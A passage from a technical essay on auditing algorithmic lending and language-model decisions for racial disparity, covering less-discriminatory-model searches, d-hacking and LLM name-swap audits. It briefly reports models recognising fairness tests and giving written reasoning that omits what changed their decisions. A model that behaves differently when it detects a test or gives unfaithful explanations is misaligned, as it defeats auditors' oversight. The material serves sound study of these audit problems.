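The German result shows how a small sample can mislead. The search fitted weights for 56 inputs using only about 200 people, a fifth of the data. Among them, it eliminated a gap of 12.3 percentage points, but on new people it narrowed the gap by only 2.2 points, and the alternative model approved 62% of would-be defaulters instead of 34%. A lender could reasonably reject that model.

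On test data, the alternative model had a higher false positive rate than the existing model in 15 of the 18 audits, although sometimes only slightly. The experiments therefore give better evidence that smaller gaps carry over to new people than that gaps can be reduced without raising the false positive rate. Gillis and colleagues treat a discovered alternative as a reason to revisit the existing model's development, rather than as a model to deploy.

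### What the limits on a search mean

A court can't identify a less discriminatory alternative just by comparing models' accuracy and disparity on existing data. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) describe a rule that would pass such a comparison but be useless for new applicants. It approves exactly the people in the development data who are known to have repaid, and everyone in a second data set of people who applied after deployment. The rule is therefore perfectly accurate on the first data set and has no disparity on the second. They propose asking whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to perform as well as the existing model in future, with a significantly smaller gap. A simple model usually deserves more confidence than a complex one fitted to the same small data set.

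Laufer and colleagues also examine the claim that accuracy makes a gap unavoidable. If two groups repay at different rates, a lender with perfect foresight would approve them at different rates. Suppose that in the loan example, 90% of approved applicants and 40% of denied applicants in each group would repay. A lender with perfect foresight would then approve 70% of White and 62.5% of Black applicants. If a model's score is the share of repayers it approves minus the share of defaulters it approves, a perfect model scores 1. Closing the gap by also approving 150 Black applicants who would default, out of 3,150 would-be defaulters in total, would lower the score to 0.95.

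The lender's actual model approves 75% of repayers and 18% of defaulters, for a score of 0.57. The gap is therefore not mathematically necessary at the lender's current level of performance. But this doesn't help the lender find a better model, because the calculation requires knowing who will repay.

Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. But a company that knew how likely each type of applicant was to repay could efficiently find a model as close to the best one as it liked. Requiring an alternative to be meaningfully better, instead of better by any amount, largely removes this difficulty.

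The researchers trained models repeatedly, picked the one with the smallest gap out of 100 and tested it on separate data. On a large income data set, the chosen decision tree had a gap 4.5 percentage points below the average of its 100 candidates, with no statistically significant loss of performance. The gap fell by a point or less for random forests and by 1.7 points for logistic regression, which also performed slightly worse. On the 1,000-person German data, no improvement was significant. The chosen German model had the smallest gap of the 100 on new data only 0.4% to 1.8% of the time, about as often as a random pick would.

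Even on the larger data set, the search often failed to select the model that later proved least discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing a company just because it considered and rejected such a model.

### Deciding when to stop

Hays and colleagues offer an answer to the objection that a search could go on forever. After t models trained by the same random process, where t is at least 2, the chance that the next one has a smaller measured gap than the best so far is at most

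1 − [(t − 1)/δ + 1]<sup>−1/(t − 1)</sup>.

With probability 1 − δ, the limit on the chance that the next model has a smaller gap holds throughout the search, so the developer can look at the results and stop at any time. Multiplying this limit by the smallest gap so far gives a cautious limit on the expected improvement, since a gap can't shrink below zero. With δ at 5% and a smallest gap of 10 percentage points, the next model will reduce the gap on average by at most 0.74 points after 100 models and 0.1 points after 1,000. The developer stops when that reduction is worth less than the cost of training another model.

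In the experiments, the actual gains from each additional model were tiny after about 60 models. The rule usually kept the search going for tens of models longer than necessary, and sometimes for many more. It also covers only the training process the developer chose, so retraining a model a thousand times with the same inputs provides no evidence about what a model with different inputs could achieve.

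### Why the winner looks better than it is

Choosing the model with the best measured ratio from many candidates tends to select one whose ratio was overestimated by chance. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 candidates that all have a true impact ratio of 0.80. The measurement errors are independent, with a standard error of 0.02, about the same as in the loan example. The best candidate will typically have a measured ratio of about 0.86, even though its true ratio is still 0.80.

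In practice, the developer usually tests every candidate on the same applicants. If those applicants happen to include unusually many strong Black applicants, every candidate looks better, so this shared luck doesn't help any one of them win. If any two candidates' errors have a correlation of ρ, the best measured ratio is on average

R + c × SE × √(1 − ρ),

where R is the true ratio, SE is the standard error and c depends on the number of candidates.

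| Candidates | c | Best ratio, independent errors | Best ratio, correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Testing every candidate model on the same data reduces the inflation but not the uncertainty, because the measured ratios can still all be too high or too low together. A developer therefore needs three sets of applicants: one to train the candidate models, one to choose between them and one to test the winner. The last set gives an unbiased estimate only if the developer uses it once, because rejecting the winner over a disappointing result and testing another model makes that set part of the search.

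Real candidates differ, so a search can still help. Suppose their true ratios vary around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and their measurement errors are independent with the same standard deviation. The best-scoring of 1,000 candidates will then have a measured ratio of about 0.89 and a true ratio of about 0.85 on average, so about half of the apparent improvement is real.

The final test is more precise if the developer runs the old and new models on the same people. Suppose that among 2,000 new Black applicants, the new model approves 120 whom the old model would deny and denies 20 whom the old model would approve. The approval rate rises by 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.6 points. Testing the models on separate groups of 2,000 would give a standard error of about 1.6 points. The developer should also check accuracy on the new data, since the German alternative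 failed mainly on accuracy.

### D-hacking and searches based on guessed race

*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) named the practice of searching for a model that looks less discriminatory on the available data but is not less discriminatory in use. The term echoes "p-hacking", in which a researcher tries many analyses until one is statistically significant. D-hacking can happen without intent to deceive, because a developer who reports the best result from an honest search will also tend to overstate it.

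A developer can improve the figure without changing the model. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) showed that a model's fairness score can change greatly depending on how it is evaluated. In the loan example, leaving out incomplete applications raised the ratio from 0.75 to 0.84. A company can reduce this risk by choosing the outcome, groups and exclusions before the search and recording how many candidate models it tried.

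Challengers can also d-hack, by choosing an alternative model after seeing the results. Suppose two models look equally good before deployment and the lender picks one at random. The models will probably perform differently on later applicants, and if the other one does better, a plaintiff can present it as the alternative the lender should have used. Laufer and colleagues therefore prefer development data for judging past conduct, though later data are more useful for deciding which model the lender should use from now on.

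A fresh sample doesn't solve the problem if the developer uses inferred race. In case 1 of the earlier example, the proxy labels 1,500 Black and 500 White applicants as Black. Candidate model A approves 100 more of the Black applicants in that group. Candidate model B approves 110 more of the White applicants in it.

| | Ratio using proxy labels | True ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 0.83 | 0.75 |
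| Candidate A | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Candidate B | 0.92 | 0.73 |

A search based on the proxy chooses candidate B, which makes the true disparity worse. New applicants from the same neighbourhoods would produce the same labelling errors, so a second test would probably confirm the choice. The developer needs a final test on people who have stated their race, even if the search has to rely on BISG.

### The Upstart dispute

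The best-documented search at a real lender ended in disagreement over accuracy. Upstart is an American company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers. In 2020 it agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model. Under the agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020), the firm would test for disparities and look for alternatives that maintained the model's ability to predict repayment.

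The monitor found no quantitative evidence that any input was a close proxy for a protected attribute. According to Relman Colfax's summary, it also found lower approval rates for Black applicants and a model that would probably have been a viable alternative. Checking individual inputs for proxies would therefore have missed the disparity.

If a search for a less discriminatory model takes longer than the time between updates, the model may change before the search is finished. Upstart updated its model before the monitor, Relman Colfax, finished its analysis. In its third report, in September 2022, Relman Colfax therefore recommended applying the same methods to the current model and future updates, instead of adopting the specific alternative.

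Upstart accepted nearly all the monitor's recommendations, but it rejected the proposed alternative because it considered the loss of accuracy unacceptable. The Student Borrower Protection Center reports that Upstart offered its own alternative, which the company said could substantially reduce approval disparities. The monitor did not validate that claim. When the monitorship ended in March 2024, the parties still disagreed about how to decide whether two models perform comparably.

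Relman Colfax's final report, quoted in American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*, criticised the assumption that an alternative model must perform exactly as well as the existing one regardless of uncertainty about how any model will perform. If two models' measured accuracy differs by less than the likely error, the data can't show which is better.

The monitor's criticism is sound, but uncertainty alone is a poor measure of what a lender can afford. Suppose 10% of the 5,700 borrowers in the loan example default. The standard error of that rate is 0.4 percentage points, so an alternative with a 10.3% default rate would be hard to distinguish from the existing model. At a lender with 57 borrowers, the standard error would be 4 points, and a ruinous model could pass as comparable. A large lender could have the opposite problem and detect losses too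 small to matter. The parties would do better to agree on an acceptable loss in money before the search, then use the uncertainty to judge whether an alternative stays within it.

### How lenders search in practice

The 2026 practitioner study by Black and colleagues found that lenders differ widely in how they search. Most of the engineers, lawyers and others interviewed described drop-one analysis as the main method. A few described training thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. One engineer's company had used generative adversarial networks, in which two models train against each other, and found them far more effective than dropping inputs.

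Lenders also measure disparity in different ways. Some use impact ratios, while others use standardised mean differences, which divide the gap in average scores by the spread of scores. One institution compared the model's predicted default rates for each group with past default rates, and considered the model low-risk if it didn't widen the historical gap. That check can't show whether another model would predict as well with a smaller disparity.

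Lenders' business managers usually decide how much accuracy to give up, often after arguments between the modelling and fair lending teams. One participant said that modellers would treat a change of 0.000001 in the AUC as meaningful. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random borrower who repays above a random one who defaults. In the loan example, with 570 defaults among 5,700 borrowers, an AUC of 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.01, which is ten thousand times the change the participant described. Comparing both models on the same borrowers would estimate the difference more precisely, but 0.000001 would still be far too small to detect.

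Some companies allowed no loss in model performance, and a former regulator described them as "0 change". Other participants pointed out that the same lenders might let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. A lender that accepts this decline for convenience has a weak argument for rejecting a much smaller loss that would reduce a disparity.

Fear of disparate treatment claims also leads many lenders to keep data on race from the people who build models. Some withhold the test results too, so a modeller may learn only that the model failed and has to be changed. One institution gives its modellers an automated bias check but limits how often they can run it, so that they can't indirectly train the model on race. As a side effect, the limit reduces selection error. Black and colleagues disagree that most methods using race in development are too risky, but many lenders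 won't adopt them without a regulator's approval.

A search may also have to reduce disparities for several groups at once. Two participants described how hard this is, since a change that helps Black applicants can hurt women or older applicants. Black and colleagues add that theorists have studied this problem at length but have not yet produced tools that lenders can readily use. Some lenders search mainly to produce documents for regulators. One lawyer's institution often skips statistical tests when a model uses only standard credit data.

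The interviews didn't include small lenders or state regulators, and they took place before the CFPB changed its rules in 2026. Participants said routine federal examinations motivated their searches more than the risk of lawsuits did. For credit cards, car loans and other credit outside housing, the CFPB has now removed much of that motivation.

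## Applying outcome audits to language models and AI agents

Lenders and employers can now ask a language model to read an application and recommend a decision. An auditor can submit the same application thousands of times, changing only the applicant's name. Most published audits of language models work this way. They measure only how the name affects the model's recommendation, while an outcome audit compares what happened to real people.

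### One system, three ratios

In the two-stage version of the loan example, a model screens applications and staff decide on those that pass. Suppose the screener is a language model that ignores names but reads everything else, including income, postcode and the applicant's reasons for borrowing. An auditor could test this system in three ways.

| Test | White | Black | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
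| Swap names on identical applications and rerun the model | 79% pass | 79% pass | 1.00 |
| Compare the model's decisions on real applicants | 80% pass | 75% pass | 0.94 |
| Follow real applicants to the final decision | 60% approved | 45% approved | 0.75 |

The name swap estimates the effect of a name when every other word stays the same. Comparing real applicants estimates the gap between Black and White applicants in use, including the effect of every other difference in their files. Following these applicants to the final decision estimates the gap in results after staff have acted on the model's output.

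All three ratios are correct, so a null result from a name swap doesn't rule out a large gap in use or in results. Swapping names holds every other input fixed, much like a regression that controls for every input. It can provide evidence of disparate treatment, but it can't detect a disparate impact that comes from income or postcode. An audit of real applicants can make the opposite mistake. If the model favoured Black names by 5 percentage points, this could cancel the gap in use, and the audit would find no gap.

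The tests also need different data. In a name swap, the auditor chooses the names and so doesn't have to fill in missing race data. The other two tests need each person's race, and guessing it introduces the same errors as any proxy. With the labels from case 1 of the earlier example, the 0.94 would appear as 0.96.

### What name swaps have found

One method for auditing language models comes from economists who sent employers fictitious résumés under different names. Anthropic's *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) applied it to Claude 2.0 and found both positive and negative discrimination. Careful wording of the prompt reduced both. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) studied the names of chatbot users rather than the names of people a model evaluates. Both companies have replaced those models many times since.

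An instruction not to discriminate can work in a short test prompt but fail when the prompt includes more realistic detail. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés and asked whether to interview the candidate. With a short prompt and an anti-discrimination instruction, the gaps in interview rates by race and gender were close to zero. When the researchers kept the instruction but added a company's name, location and description of its culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash interviewed Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones. For Mistral Small 24B, a smaller open-weight model, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Some combinations of model, context and instruction produced gaps of up to 15 points. The gaps consistently favoured Black or female candidates, and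 they persisted when the researchers deleted all language about diversity from Meta's company description.

Asking the models to reason in writing before answering removed the racial gap in one setting, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the demographic signal changed, and found no mention of race or gender in its written reasoning. An auditor therefore has to compare decisions rather than rely on the model's explanations.

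Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. It made different decisions about the two candidates in 1,396 pairs, choosing the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. Only these pairs carry information about the gap, and McNemar's test uses them alone. Without a small correction, it is

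z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (953 − 443) / √1,396 = 13.6.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points (Llama-3.1-8B), although two of the nine results would not remain significant after correcting for testing 14 models. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations. They have good evidence for the later models, but they tested only one model from the earlier generation.

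The newest models show smaller effects, at least with short prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black names 0.2 percentage points less often than White names (95% interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more), but their ratings favored Black names by 0.047 on a five-point scale. In lending and triage, the rankings were too noisy to exclude a penalty as large as the one an earlier study reported.

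This null result doesn't contradict the 2025 finding, because Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found almost no disparity until they added a company's details. Audits also don't all find disparities in the same direction. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports a disadvantage for Black men that didn't extend to all Black candidates. A lender can't infer from any of these studies what outcomes its own prompt will produce.

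### What a name carries

Names chosen to signal race can also signal social class. In *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), the perceived social class of the test names closely tracked their intended race. Across 7,909 decisions by four models, White male names scored lowest in every hiring test that showed a significant difference. The effect was small, and it could be a response to class as much as to race.

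First names also suggest age. An American called Gary is probably older than one called Dustin, so an auditor who uses both as typical White names also varies the applicants' apparent age. Morla and colleagues did not test age. To measure its effect, an auditor would need to state ages or graduation dates in the applications.

Using only a few names per group adds an error that more runs can't reduce. Suppose approval rates vary among names of the same race with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With two names per group, the standard error of the racial gap from this source alone is 2 points, even after a million runs. With 50 names per group, it is 0.4 points.

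A name can also be too weak a signal of race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to infer the user's race from various cues. GPT-5.2 identified users with typically Black names as Black only 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the list of names, compared with 99% when the prompt stated their race. A model may therefore treat two names alike because it has not inferred a race from either.

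The main experiment used 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice. It signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. Names usually produced near-equal answers, while dialect and explicit statements often produced gaps. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave clearly opposite racial gaps. About a third of the single-cue results differed in direction from the majority, which isn't necessarily right.

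Translating a request into African American English to signal race also changes its grammar and formality, so the resulting gap in the model's answers isn't purely an effect of race. But people who write that way would get the different answer regardless of the reason, so the gap still belongs in an audit of outcomes.

Deleting names from job applications doesn't remove every cue to an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a college alumni group. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

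### When the test affects the answer

Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four job applications that were identical except for the applicants' names. When asked what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked all four candidates equally every time. These ties don't show that the models were hiding a preference, because the models also ranked candidates equally when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. Identical applications can't show which candidate a model would prefer in a realistic field.

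The researchers therefore disguised the test by varying the quality of the applications and balancing the names across them. Models then identified it as a fairness test without prompting only 2% of the time. When a multiple-choice question offered that answer, they chose it 70% of the time, but they also chose it 74% of the time for requests with no racial contrast, because the question had suggested it.

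Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in the rankings, at least as much as the largest demographic effect the study measured. An auditor who always lists the White candidate first would mistake this order effect for a racial preference, so the order has to be random.

Rewording the instructions seemed to reverse the racial gap in ratings because the Black and White names in that part of the experiment had appeared on different applications, the same kind of mix effect as at Berkeley. When the researchers compared similar applications, the apparent effect shrank from −0.32 to −0.01. Changing a few words may therefore matter less than changing the context, as Karvonen and Marks did.

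Average scores can also hide changes in a model's behaviour. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries, varying the candidate's name. The facts stayed largely the same, but the strongest praise and criticism varied with the name, especially in the open-source models. In a simulated hiring process, this made decisions less stable in both directions rather than consistently harming one group. Comparing the spread of scores as well as their averages could reveal the problem.

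### Comparing real users

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) tested how three open-weight models answer advice questions in conditions closer to real use. They added the same questions to each of more than 34,000 conversations by people who had reported their own age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics.

Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged $342 and was at most $883. In the other areas, which included medical and legal advice, the largest gap was 4.9 points. Yet recommended salaries could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's group did.

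If the topics of users' previous chats differ between groups, controlling for topic would hide part of the disparity in the model's salary suggestions, just as controlling for product can hide steering. The group gaps would look smaller, even though having chatted about travel is a poor reason to suggest a different salary.

This experiment still doesn't fully compare users, because everyone asked the same final question. In practice, people ask about different things and respond differently to the first answer. As OpenAI noted in its study, an auditor can't replay a whole chat under another name, since a different first reply might have led the user to write something else. To measure the full gap that occurs in actual use, a company has to compare real conversations, usually with inferred race, which adds uncertainty.

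Small groups are another problem. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) compared companion chatbots' responses across user groups. For GPT-4.1, differences by demographic group were smaller than differences by psychological risk or attachment to the chatbot. This result is worth following up, but the groups were too small to establish equal treatment.

### Following the decisions people make

Staff may correct a model's bias or copy it. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates for interview in 1,526 simulated hiring scenarios. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, they chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Auditors therefore can't assume that human review will correct a biased recommendation.

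People did better in a study of a real recruitment platform. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters searching by hand produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and that more deliberation made them fairer still. This is compatible with the earlier result, because starting from an AI's recommendation is a different task from starting with a search box.

Assigning people to a system at random is the cleanest way to measure its effect. Jabarian and Henkel did this in *Voice AI in Firms* with 70,000 applicants for real jobs, who were interviewed by either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. An auditor could calculate the impact ratio for each interview method and attribute any difference beyond chance to the interviewer. According to Chicago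 Booth, applicants reported half as much gender discrimination with the AI, but this survey figure does not measure hiring rates.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent audit of deployed hiring software, examined about 4.2 million real applications. The vendor, pymetrics, had scored them from online games, without a language model. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But among the 772 positions with enough data to test, 10.6% had a ratio for Black applicants below 0.8 and a gap that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Race was missing for 60% of applicants, so these results depend on who chose to report it.

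Bommasani and colleagues also followed individuals across employers. Of the applicants who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time. On average, 41.8% of applications in the data got a negative recommendation. If each application had independently had that chance, only about 0.02% of these applicants would have got ten negative recommendations. Some positions are more selective than others, which explains part of the gap, but the researchers still found more repeated rejection than chance would produce. Employers that rely on the same language model could create a similar pattern, and an audit of one employer wouldn't find it.

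*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) used real outcomes from a financial technology company, but it studied loan prices rather than approvals, had to infer race, and didn't examine a language model.

### Agents that act in several steps

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as requesting documents or looking up records, before it reaches a decision. Despite its name, *AgentFairBench* tested single responses. One condition let the model request more information, but it never received any.

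An AI agent can introduce bias when it gathers information. Suppose it checks the employment history of 30% of Black applicants and 10% of White applicants, and rejects anyone whose history it checks but can't verify. Comparing applicants with the same verification result would hide the effect of checking one group more often. The auditor should report each group's rate of checks as a separate outcome, alongside the final ratio.

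Name swaps also become harder if the agent can search the web, because a fictitious applicant's name may bring up real people with different histories. The auditor would have to supply fixed search results to isolate the effect of the name, then test the live system separately.

### Thousands of runs, few independent observations

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so auditors often run each one many times. These runs aren't independent, because they share the same résumé. If n runs come in sets of m, and ρ is the correlation between runs in a set, the effective sample size is

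n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If 50 résumés are run 100 times each and the measured quantity has a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same résumé, the 5,000 runs are equivalent to about 99 independent runs. For a pass rate near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, not the 0.7 points calculated by treating all the runs as independent. More runs of the same résumés could never raise the effective number above 100. Running 1,000 résumés five times each would also take 5,000 runs, but they would be equivalent to about 1,667 independent runs.

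Auditors have to measure correlation in the quantity they report. Two runs of a strong résumé will both tend to pass, but the difference in outcome between a Black and a White name on that résumé may be much less correlated from run to run, because the résumé's quality cancels out. Gao and colleagues had four pairs of candidates per job posting, and accounting for this grouping changed none of their main conclusions.

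An auditor who doesn't want to assume a single correlation can use the clustered standard error in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024):

SE<sub>clustered</sub> = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ].

Here s is a score, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different runs i and j on the same résumé. If a résumé's runs tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are positive and the standard error grows.

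The harm rate in a safety test depends on whether prompts or responses are counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examined Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which had flagged harmful output for 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2% (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%). Anthropic had collected five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not publish how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters most to users because they receive responses.

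### Measuring the noise first

Many audits report a flip rate, the share of cases in which changing the name changes the decision. Some of those decisions would have changed even if the name had stayed the same. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran unchanged medical cases ten times through a model that made a series of clinical decisions. Pairs of runs disagreed on a decision 8.7% of the time, and across six models the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

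A flip rate close to this noise level doesn't show that the model is fair. If the model approves the same application with probability p₁ under one name and p₂ under another, the expected flip rate is

½ [2p₁(1 − p₁) + 2p₂(1 − p₂)] + (p₁ − p₂)².

Part of the flip rate is the average disagreement between two runs under the same name. Suppose the model approves each application with 60% probability under a White name and 45% under a Black name. The same-name disagreement is 48.75%, and the 15-point gap raises the flip rate only to 51%. An auditor who looked only at flips could dismiss a severe disparity as noise. Counting how many flips favour each group, as McNemar's test does, would reveal the disparity, unless opposite effects in different cases cancel out.

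Comparing many groups can make noise look like a disparity. Morla and colleagues admit that an early draft of their study compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two identical runs, and took the resulting ratio of about 2.4 for a substantial disparity. But the range of six random scores is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so chance alone would produce a ratio nearly that large. The noise baseline has to use the same number of draws as the comparison.

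### A model that changes after the audit

A provider may update its language model while the lender's software stays the same. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, but Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's later GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points and that its GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap, so an audit of one model would have been a poor guide to the gap in the next.

Audit results can depend on a model's settings as well as its version. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 24 configurations of 17 models. None of 1,386 demographic comparisons was significant after correction, but the share of responses giving the reference patient a high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. A smaller experiment in the same paper found no significant gap in opioid decisions, but this is weak evidence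 of equal treatment because the data could not exclude racial or sex gaps of about 20 points.

A repeat test does not need to be large. If a model gives different answers for 5.8% of name pairs, as GPT-3.5-turbo did, about 1,100 independent pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a 2-percentage-point gap. A lender could run that many whenever the model, prompt or settings change, and should also restart its count of real outcomes each time.

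### Counting behaviour with an automatic grader

The same statistics apply when the outcome is in the model's text, such as a refusal, a false statement or an attempt to deceive. Reading every response takes a lot of time, so researchers often use another language model to count these outcomes. Its errors distort the count just as errors in a proxy for race distort the estimated size of a racial group.

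If t is the true rate of the behaviour, d the share of real cases the grader detects and f the share of clean responses it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = t × d + (1 − t) × f.

Suppose the grader detects 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of clean responses.

| True rate | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90% | 1.98% | 2.9% |
| 2% | 1.80% | 1.96% | 3.8% |

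The behaviour has become twice as common, but the measured rate has risen by only about a third. False alarms make up most of the flags in both rows because the behaviour is rare.

The error can also create a difference where none exists. If a new model's writing style raises the grader's false alarm rate to 3%, a true rate of 1% will appear as 3.9%, which is higher than the doubled rate in the table. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that grader quality can differ between models and that even a modest remaining bias can reverse a close comparison. In an audit by group, the same problem would arise if the grader misread one dialect more often than another.

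Repeated ratings from the same grader add less information than their number suggests. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between repeated ratings of the same item on one benchmark. With correlations that high, ten ratings provide only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

### Repairing the count by hand

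*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the grader's two error rates on a sample that people have labelled. The auditor can then reverse the formula:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (d − f).

This works well for common behaviour but poorly for rare behaviour. Estimating a 2% false alarm rate from 500 human-labelled clean responses gives a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. That alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of 0.7 points, which makes the estimate almost useless when the true rate is 1%. Reducing the corrected rate's standard error to 0.1 points would take about 25,000 labelled clean responses.

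Checking the flagged responses directly takes less work. If the true rate among 10,000 responses is 1%, the grader flags about 288, and reviewers would confirm 90 of them, which shows that the rate is at least 0.9%. To put an upper limit on the rate, reviewers can also read 1,000 of the unflagged responses. They would expect to find about one case that the grader missed, and finding one would put the upper limit at about 1.4% with 95% confidence.

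With a true rate of 2%, the grader would flag about 376 of 10,000 responses and reviewers would confirm 180, so the rate would be at least 1.8%. About 1,700 hand checks are enough to show that the behaviour was more common in the second set. Reviewers should not know which model or group a response came from, and two people should review some of the responses to measure how often they disagree. If reviewers can't settle some cases, the auditor can report the rate twice, as with applicants of unknown race, first counting all of those cases as the behaviour and then counting none of them.

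An auditor can test the whole procedure by planting a known disparity. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with medical rankings. When they planted an effect of 0.50 places, they recovered 0.48, but when they planted 0.10, the interval around their estimate included zero. A null result from that test is therefore evidence against a large gap but says little about a small one.

For the lender's language model, this means publishing the name-swap result beside the ratios at the screen and at the final decision, and splitting each by product in case the prompt works differently for secured and unsecured loans. If the lender tried many prompts and kept the one with the smallest gap, the published figures should come from applications that were not used to choose the prompt. Similarly, Morla and colleagues keep part of their test set secret because a developer who has seen the questions can tune a model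 to them.
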